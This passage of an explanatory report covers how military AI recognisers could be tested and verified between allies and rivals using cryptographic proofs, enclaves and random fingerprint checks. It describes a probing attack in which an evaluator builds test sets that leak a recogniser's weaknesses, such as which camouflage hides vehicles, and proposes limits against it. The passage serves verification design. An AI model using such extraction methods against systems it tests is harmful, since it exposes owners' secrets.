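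Cryptographic proofs avoid that problem but are slow. If each of 2,000 test questions needed one zkLLM proof, the proofs would take nine days on one machine. At $2 an hour for a GPU, they would cost about $430, a tiny fraction of the price of a field trial. Proofs would be harder for much larger models and for agents that may run for hours on one task. Spot checks are thousands of times faster, but each one reveals some of the model's weights to the checker, which may be unacceptable for a secret recogniser.

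Researchers are also trying to prove how developers trained a model, which could help show that the developers had not used the test data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the work this takes for models of 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, but it adds up measurements of individual operations and does not time full runs.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof can show that a test result was computed correctly, but the evaluator still chooses the tests. Even a perfect proof that a sentry system detected 98% of intruders would be misleading if all the intruders in the test walked upright. Outsiders therefore need at least a description of the test set, such as how many images show crawling people or snow, and that description may itself be sensitive. A proof also cannot make up for a small test, so a pass on 84 items remains weak evidence.

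The model in the field may also differ from the one that was tested. Schnabl and colleagues address this for cloud services by running the customer's session in an enclave that checks the model's fingerprint against the published one before the model answers. A drone could run the same check when it starts up. But an enemy who recovers a downed drone has plenty of time to attack its enclave, and compressing or retraining a model changes its fingerprint, so the new version needs a new test.

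Inspectors could instead check the fingerprints of drones they choose at random from a depot, as they chose the warhead detectors. If a tenth of a large fleet carried a different model, 29 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one such drone. Like the warhead comparison, this proves only that the models are alike, and the tested model can still be bad.

The method cannot verify how sensors or operators perform. An enclave can confirm that a recogniser labelled a stored image "lorry", but not that the camera on a muddy drone would have produced that image or that the operator would have noticed a wrong label. Cameras that sign their recordings could prove where the images came from, but an enclave can verify only computations, so someone still has to watch the field trial itself. The method works best on recorded data, for instance when an outsider wants to confirm a recogniser's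 score on thousands of images from a trial that cleared reviewers attended.

### How repeated answers leak a secret

Even a test result that says only "pass" or "fail" reveals some information about the system. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit on average, where a bit is the information that distinguishes two equally likely possibilities. A series of n such answers has 2ⁿ possible patterns, so ten answers can distinguish up to 1,024 possibilities.

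If a recogniser's range is a secret whole number of metres from 1 to 1,024, an evaluator could ask whether it exceeds 512 metres, then keep halving the remaining possibilities with each question. The tenth answer would give the exact range.

A pass-or-fail answer reveals less when it is predictable. If everyone is 95% sure that the system will pass, the answer reveals about 0.29 bits on average. A "fail" would reveal 4.3 bits, but it is unlikely. A percentage score reveals more than a pass or fail, up to 6.7 bits on average if the evaluator rounds it to a whole number, because there are 101 possible scores.

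An evaluator who cannot see the model can also choose tests to extract a particular fact about it. A recogniser might label 874 of 1,000 images correctly. The evaluator adds one picture of a lorry under a new kind of cover and runs the test again. If the number correct is still 874, the recogniser missed the lorry and the cover works. After 100 reruns, the evaluator would have a catalogue of covers that hide a lorry.

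Releasing only "pass" or "fail" slows this down but doesn't stop it. If the pass mark is 850 correct answers, the evaluator could assemble a set of images on which the model gets exactly 849 right, then add one more. The model would pass only if it got the added image right. Limiting the number of tests, setting a minimum size for each, and refusing test sets that nearly duplicate an earlier one give better protection.

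Secrecy on both sides makes such abuse harder to notice, because an owner who cannot see the questions cannot tell whether they are fair tests or an attempt to map the recogniser's weaknesses. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the auditor agrees the tests with a regulator beforehand. A military version would need someone whom both the programme and the evaluator trust to read the questions. Hidden tests also leak information to developers, because a developer who keeps submitting slightly different models to the same test gradually learns what scores well.

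The warhead method can also leak information. Marleau and colleagues warn that any failed comparison reveals part of the preload, and that if the neutron source failed to fire, the inspector would see all of it. A misaligned detector that always counts 10 too many would go unnoticed in one measurement, because the count varies by about 71 by chance. Averaged over 450 measurements, the random variation falls to about 3, and the extra 10 becomes noticeable. An inspector could therefore learn something about the warhead from a long series of passed comparisons.

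### Sharing results with allies

In 2010 and 2011, American and British teams practised verification on each other by playing two invented nuclear powers, Tachonia and Avalonia, which had agreed to reduce their arsenals. The teams negotiated which instruments to use and who would do what, and ended with a visit to verify the dismantling of an Avalonian warhead (Hauck and Russell, 2016, *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*).

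The clearest public examples of allied AI testing are civilian. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that American and British government institutes both test the safeguards on its models, with daily contact at critical times. Anthropic owns the models and wants the institutes' help. An air force would reveal more by letting a foreign red team test a drone's recogniser, and public examples of allies red-teaming each other's military AI are scarce.

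A private test could help allies learn whether a partner's recogniser mistakes their vehicles for the enemy's, which is the question they care about most. One country would supply 400 infrared images of its own vehicles, and the other would supply its recogniser. An enclave would report only how many vehicles the recogniser labelled as hostile. If it reported 6, neither country would have seen the other's secrets, but the recogniser's owner could not repair the fault without knowing which images caused it. The allies would therefore have to agree beforehand on what each must share after a bad result.

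Full joint red-teaming would find more weaknesses, because a foreign team brings attacks the home team has not thought of. It would also teach each ally how to defeat the other's equipment. A country could limit what it reveals by starting the joint tests with an older version of the system, or by withholding its newest attacks, though withholding attacks would lead its partner to overestimate how well the system resists attack.

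### Building confidence between rivals

Rivals need different information. A government that fears a neighbour's border drones wants to know that they will not open fire by mistake after losing their radio link. It would also like to know how to blind them, but the neighbour will never disclose that. Confidence-building measures are meant to supply the first kind of information. They are steps, often voluntary, that states take to make their behaviour more predictable to one another. During the Cold War they included direct telephone lines between capitals and invitations to observe military exercises.

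*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists proposals from a workshop that OpenAI and a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, organised. The proposals include crisis hotlines, sharing information about incidents, published descriptions of models, marks that identify AI-generated content, joint red-teaming and table-top exercises, and shared test data. The workshop dealt with general-purpose models rather than recognisers or drones. Its participants favoured such measures partly because states can start small and change or drop them more easily than a treaty.

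Shoker and colleagues also argue that safety research is separate enough from performance research for rivals to cooperate on safety without helping each other improve performance. This is less convincing for weapons, because the results of a camouflage test would also help an attacker. Rivals could more easily share tests for accidents, such as what a vehicle does when its link fails near a border, and leave out tests of attacks.

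Even an honest test may not settle a dispute, because states sometimes want others to misjudge their capabilities. Marleau and colleagues note that a host might deliberately fail a test occasionally to keep others uncertain, and recall Saddam Hussein's statement that he wanted his neighbours to believe he had nuclear weapons. A government might likewise want its rivals to think its drones are more reliable or more dangerous than they are.

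Rivals would also struggle to agree on the equipment. An enclave's signature is only as trustworthy as the company that made the chip, and few governments would trust a rival's chip maker. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' enclaves and letting each party choose which result to believe. But every enclave would then hold the secrets, and a flaw in any one of them could expose the model. Rivals could instead build the instrument together from parts that both sides can examine, but this is slow even for friendly countries. Britain and Norway began work on such an instrument in 2007, to check a single ratio, and in 2015 were still working out how to interpret its results outside the laboratory.
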